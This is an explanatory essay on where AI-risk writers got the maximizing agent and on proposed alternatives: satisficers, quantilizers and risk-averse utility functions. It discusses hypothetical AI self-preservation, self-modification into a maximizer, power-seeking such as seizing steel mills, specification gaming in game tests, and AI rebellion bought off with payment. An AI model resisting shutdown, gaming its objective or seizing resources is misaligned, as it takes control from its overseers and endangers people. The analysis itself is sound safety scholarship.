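The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized Omohundro's ideas. In a 2012 article he used "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Philosophers have discussed means and ends since Aristotle, so the last phrase isn't evidence that Bostrom took anything from Newell and Simon, whose General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis.

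Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro and Bostrom as the most prominent advocates of "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom defined a convergent goal as one that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many final goals and in many situations.

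Much of this argument works without the full theory of expected utility. Suppose an agent can go through a door that leads to outcome X or a door behind which it can choose between Y and Z. If nobody knows what the agent wants, and each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, it has a two in three chance of preferring the second door. The agent only has to pick the outcome it likes best, without averaging anything, so Bostrom could say little about the axioms.

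Bostrom was more explicit in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, where he described an ideal Bayesian agent that starts with a probability for each possible world, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected utility. He said no real computer could reach this ideal. The description resembles both Hutter's agent and the textbooks' rational agent, so we can't tell from the resemblance alone which he had in mind.

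Hibbard gave a different reason for utility functions. He argued that an agent's preferences must be complete and transitive if it is to choose a most preferred outcome, and that a utility function can express any such preferences. He refers to von Neumann and Morgenstern in defining a rational agent, and his book also covers "universal AI", Hutter's subject, so he drew on at least two of the routes. His argument holds for an agent that must choose a most preferred outcome, but an agent doesn't always need one. The job-seeker can rule out every job that is worse than another and take any that remains.

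Russell is the clearest case of the AI route, because he helped create it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on AI risk, he called machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, which is nearly the definition in his textbook. Tarsney credits the same book with the remark that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, a household version of Omohundro's chess example. Russell used the model in order to criticize it, since his main proposal was to stop giving machines fixed objectives.

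Even Russell drew on economics. Russell and Subramanian noted in 1995 that economists use perfect rationality as an abstract model for forecasting and for designing markets. In *Human Compatible*, Russell explained utility through von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

### Which route has the best evidence?

The writers' vocabulary and their reasons for maximization often came from different places.

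| Writer | Main vocabulary | Reason for maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Hutter | Agents and rewards | Takes it from decision theory as given |
| Omohundro | Rational economic agents | Axioms, restated as ways to lose resources |
| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | Utilities and dominated strategies | Similar losses, plus the theorems of Wald and Cox |
| Bostrom | Final and instrumental goals | Mostly assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its goals |
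| Hibbard | Agents and utility functions | An agent needs complete and transitive preferences to identify a best outcome |
| Russell | Machines and objectives | Axioms, along with the model he had taught for decades |

The strongest evidence against the idea that writers on AI risk got the maximizing agent from AI textbooks is Omohundro's own account. In several talks he named economists and mathematicians as his sources, and he changed the form of their argument, which required more than a superficial knowledge of it. Yudkowsky's refusal to rely on textbooks is further evidence.

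The textbook can't be ruled out as a source, however. Russell and Norvig's chapter on utility presents the axioms and a version of the money pump, so a reader could have learned the whole argument there. In the slides *Minds Making Minds*, Omohundro (2011) listed von Neumann's economic agents, Russell and Norvig's "rational agent approach to AI" and Hutter's work together. By 2012 he was writing that rational economic behavior had become the foundation of modern AI, and he referred readers to the textbook for a good description. These references came several years after his main argument, and they show that he regarded the textbook's agent and the economists' agent as the same, but not that he learned of one through the other. The textbook's third edition, dated 2010, thanks Omohundro and Yudkowsky, but it is also too late to settle the question. The thanks show that the two men were in contact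 with Russell and Norvig, and influence could have run in either direction.

The best evidence against direct reading is how much reached these writers secondhand. Yudkowsky credits Omohundro for one example and relies on theorems that he says he can't simplify. Bostrom built on Omohundro, and Hutter treated decision theory as already established. Omohundro himself may have learned the theory from one of the graduate economics texts he mentioned, rather than from the books of 1944 and 1954. In that case "economics" would describe his route better than "direct reading", but we can't tell from his citations which it was.

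These citations don't lead to RAND either, because von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage developed their theories elsewhere. RAND's clearest contribution to the AI-risk literature came later, through reinforcement learning. Tarsney describes a group of theorems about power-seeking, including a 2021 result that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved using Markov decision processes. The agent in that result maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, as in Bellman's equation. Tarsney himself uses decision trees, which allow any utility function over final outcomes.

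Recent writers often adopt the maximizing agent without choosing a source for it. Tarsney calls expected utility maximization the standard assumption about rational agents in machine learning and AI safety. He cites Yudkowsky for the argument that training would remove agents that are vulnerable to sure losses, but is skeptical of it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also reports that researchers have traditionally expected advanced AI to act like a maximizer, citing Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It objects that maximizing is too hard to compute and that the theory reveals little about actual AI systems.

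*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still introduces the maximizing agent through economics and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It then adds a more practical reason to think about objectives, which is that developers train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, with a numerical reward for their actions. In that case, the objective exists because developers wrote it down, so explaining it doesn't require the theorem's axioms. But a system trained on a reward may not end up pursuing it, and the survey says a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

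## Did writers on AI risk consider satisficing machines?

Writers on AI risk knew about satisficing by 2011, and the best known of those who examined it concluded that it wouldn't make a powerful machine safe. Simon had proposed satisficing as a way to choose with little information and computing power. These writers wanted to know whether it would also limit what a very capable machine did to reach its goal. They mostly discussed machines that accept any action whose expected utility is above a threshold, but Bostrom also considered a machine that, like Simon's satisficer, examines its options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one.

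### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. A maximizer would turn as much of the world as it could into paperclips. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a satisficer that sounds much safer because it only needs its expected number of paperclips to reach nine, for example by being 90% sure that it has made ten.

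Armstrong objects that a maximizer nearly always achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position. A satisficer with a plan that meets its target could therefore also do so by rewriting itself as a maximizer and leaving the planning to the new version. This is easier than following the original plan if that plan is complicated and the machine can easily change its own program.

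A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer must rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected number before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected number to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

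The post's title claims more than the argument proves. In most cases, rewriting itself is one acceptable option among several, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer it. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she was. Even with a target of nine, she could decide before the toss to refuse the first offer. Armstrong answered that a satisficer who plans ahead like this already behaves like a maximizer. That is true when only the best strategy meets the target, but several strategies would meet an easier target.

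Simon's satisficer lowers its aspiration level when no option meets it. Sally could instead lower her target to 8.5 and play the game without changing anything else about herself. Armstrong's argument is strongest against a machine that has a fixed, demanding target and can easily rewrite its own program.

### Why a modest goal might not be enough

Armstrong's satisficer would also accept some strange gambles. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips gives an average of ten, which meets the target of nine, although the machine would almost certainly end up with none. Another commenter suggested capping the value of each outcome at nine before taking the average. The gamble would then be worth only 0.009, so the machine would prefer a guaranteed nine paperclips.

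This change, however, makes the machine a maximizer with an upper limit on its utility, and Armstrong expected such a machine to count its paperclips over and over. Bostrom made the same argument in *Superintelligence*. He imagined a machine whose goal is to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. Once it has made a million, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly or that its memory is accurate, so it could keep checking and build more and more computers to help.

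Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the machine is 99.99% sure it has succeeded. If another count would make it 99.999% sure, counting again adds 0.00009 to its expected utility and stopping adds nothing, so the machine should count again.

This argument assumes that checking doesn't reduce the machine's utility. If each count reduced utility by 0.0001, the machine would stop. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests other ways to discourage large projects, such as short time horizons and risk-averse preferences. But the designer has to penalize the right things. A machine penalized only for its own use of electricity, for instance, could have other machines do the counting.

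Bostrom also considered keeping the machine's goal but changing how it chooses a plan. It would stop searching as soon as it found one with at least a 95% chance of success, which is close to Simon's stopping rule. He objected that the first such plan the machine finds might be the one that maximizes its chance of success, with all the counting and construction that plan involves.

### What a threshold allows

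Both men's arguments against thresholds rest on a simple fact. If the threshold is t, the acceptable actions are all those with

EU(a) ≥ t.

If any action meets this condition, so does the action with the highest expected utility. A threshold therefore never rules out the action a maximizer would choose, though it also allows others.

Suppose a machine has three plans for making a million paperclips.

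| Plan | Chance of success | Acceptable at 95%? | Acceptable at 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build one factory | 96% | Yes | No |
| Build ten factories | 98% | Yes | No |
| Seize every steel mill in the world | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |

With a threshold of 95%, all three plans pass what Newell and Simon called the test, so a satisficer that examines its options in order takes whichever plan its generator produces first. A person would probably think of the one-factory plan first, but Bostrom warned that plans that seem natural to people may not seem natural to a superintelligent machine.

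This is a good reason not to rely on the stopping rule alone, but it doesn't show that the machine would find the extreme plan first. A designer might be able to make it examine small, familiar plans before large ones. Bostrom allowed that there might be better ways to build a satisficer. Armstrong kept working on the problem. *Satisficer*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists four more of his posts from March and April 2015, including "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" and "Creating a satisficer".

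The later *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* revives Simon's word "aspiration". In the simplest design, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity *equal* to a target. This can rule out the maximizer's action, which would overshoot the target, but it doesn't rule out every extreme action. An agent with a target of nine paperclips could take a 1-in-1,000 chance of making 9,000 and otherwise make none.

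Some readers thought the discussion started from the wrong kind of machine. One member of the reading group cited Simon, arguing that people satisfice because optimizing takes too much computation, and that an intelligent machine would have to do the same. Another replied that natural selection had made human minds messy, but that a designer could simply give a machine one utility function. Simon's point about computation is a reason to doubt that anyone could build an exact maximizer, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's question of whether a satisficer would be safe.

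### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design in 2015, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented it as a formal version of satisficing. It works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
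3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, such as the top 10%.
4. Pick an action at random from that part, in proportion to its original probability.

MIRI's example of a dangerous maximizer is a program that makes money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. Suppose people trade as shown here, and q is 0.1.

| Action | Profit | Probability for a person | Probability for the quantilizer |
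|---|---|---|---|
| Trade cautiously | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trade skillfully | 20 | 0.0999 | 0.999 |
| Crash the market | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The average profit is about 6.6 for people and 21 for the quantilizer. The risk of a market crash rises from 1 in 10,000 with people to 1 in 1,000 with the quantilizer. A maximizer would always crash the market, and a satisficer with a threshold of 20 might crash it.

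The risk can't rise any further, because a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If D(a) is the original probability of an action, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability and c(a) is the harm the action does, then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The table shows the worst case, where every harmful action is in the top 10%. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, and Taylor showed that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves higher expected utility.

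If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates people, but if q is 0.0001, it crashes the market every time in this example, as a maximizer would.

The design also avoids the problem Armstrong raised. MIRI pointed out that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would rarely hand a task over to a maximizer, a quantilizer with a moderate q would rarely do so either.

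### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on harm is useful only if the trusted distribution is safe. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk may be acceptable, but a tenfold increase could turn a 5% risk into a 50% risk. Good solutions must also be common enough in the distribution. If only one in a million of the things people try would cure a disease, q would have to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to find a cure reliably. Harm could then be a million times as likely.

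Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, identified another assumption. He divided the true value of an action into the part the designer wrote down, U, and a hidden part the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part averages at least −k when people act, and is never more than c for any action. Then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

expected U − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

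The last term is there because hidden benefits can conceal hidden harms. If half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half do a hidden harm of 100, the average is zero and the distribution looks safe. But if all the harmful actions rank in the top half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions, each doing a hidden harm of 100.

If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee, and the quantilizer has none. *when to use quantilization*, which explains the same analysis more plainly, suggests that this is the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous machine, because its actions could have enormous good or bad effects long afterward. The quantilizer's guarantee may hold for narrower tasks.

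MIRI added that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, so with q = 0.1, a harmful plan that takes three separate choices could become 1,000 times as likely.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, giving the program a score in each that only roughly matched what he wanted. In one game, a jointed figure was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A program trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

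The quantilizers did better than the maximizers by the true measure in all three games. But they did substantially better than programs that imitated people only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory's guarantee applied. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the alternatives, but these results support that claim only for the comparison with maximizers.

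### Do current AI systems maximize?

Most of these arguments are older than today's language models, which first learn by imitating human text. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, complained that studies of superintelligence relied on an abstraction first developed as an idealized model of human decision-makers. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that large language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind". It adds that their goals seem roughly human because they learned from human writing, and that it is hard to imagine one endlessly counting and recounting paperclips.

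The same AI Frontiers article warned that a newer kind of training might push models back toward the strange behavior that earlier writers had predicted. Developers now train reasoning models in a second stage, which rewards chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien.

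That warning weakens the article's first argument, which credits most of the gains in reasoning to imitation. The more of a model's ability comes from the second stage, the less its humanlike conversation shows about how it will pursue a goal. But a system trained to score well won't necessarily maximize anything once it is in use.

Tarsney expects people to build systems that act more independently, because systems that can carry out complex plans could replace human labor. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that capable agents will come closer to the maximizing model as they remove wasteful inconsistencies. Neither argument shows how broad an agent's goals will be. A chess program can be superhuman while considering only legal moves, and it has no reason to acquire more computers if that is never one of its options.

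### Does maximizing lead to power-seeking?

Even if future systems do maximize expected utility, it is unclear how often they would seek power. Tarsney finds an "element of truth" in the claim that they would, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction. Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes W and X, and another to a choice between Y and Z. Neither door obviously gives the agent more power, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict which it will take. If a third door leads to a choice among all four outcomes, the agent does at least as well there whatever its goals. This fits Tarsney's conclusion that predictions of power-seeking are more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

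Tarsney also discusses two philosophers who are more skeptical. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are useful for many purposes but doesn't count power among them. David Thorstad argues that the formal results on power-seeking don't strongly support fears of catastrophe. Both mainly criticize the existing arguments rather than trying to prove that AI systems won't seek power.

Satisficing would not necessarily remove the tendency to keep more options open. If one door leads only to X and another leads to a choice between Y and Z, a maximizer with unknown goals has a two in three chance of preferring the second door. A satisficer has the same chance of choosing it if the three outcomes are equally likely to be acceptable and it examines them in random order, then heads for the first acceptable one.

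### Making AI averse to risk

A recent proposal keeps the maximizing agent but changes its utility function. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems so that each extra dollar or unit of computing power matters less to them than the last. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is to be able to pay a system with bad goals not to rebel.

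The recommended utility function for wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α measures aversion to risk. Suppose α is 0.01 and a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning vast resources and otherwise leaves the system with nothing. Utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A system that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it were sure of being paid.

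The offer works only if the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would fail with a machine that was nearly certain to win. Bostrom's paperclip counter has a similar problem, since a machine with limited utility still prefers a higher chance of getting it. Too much risk aversion also causes trouble. With α = 1, a system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

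Forethought acknowledges that exact maximization is generally too hard to compute and that real systems' preferences will probably be messy. It treats the utility function as an ideal to aim for in training, and expects even a loose approximation to help.
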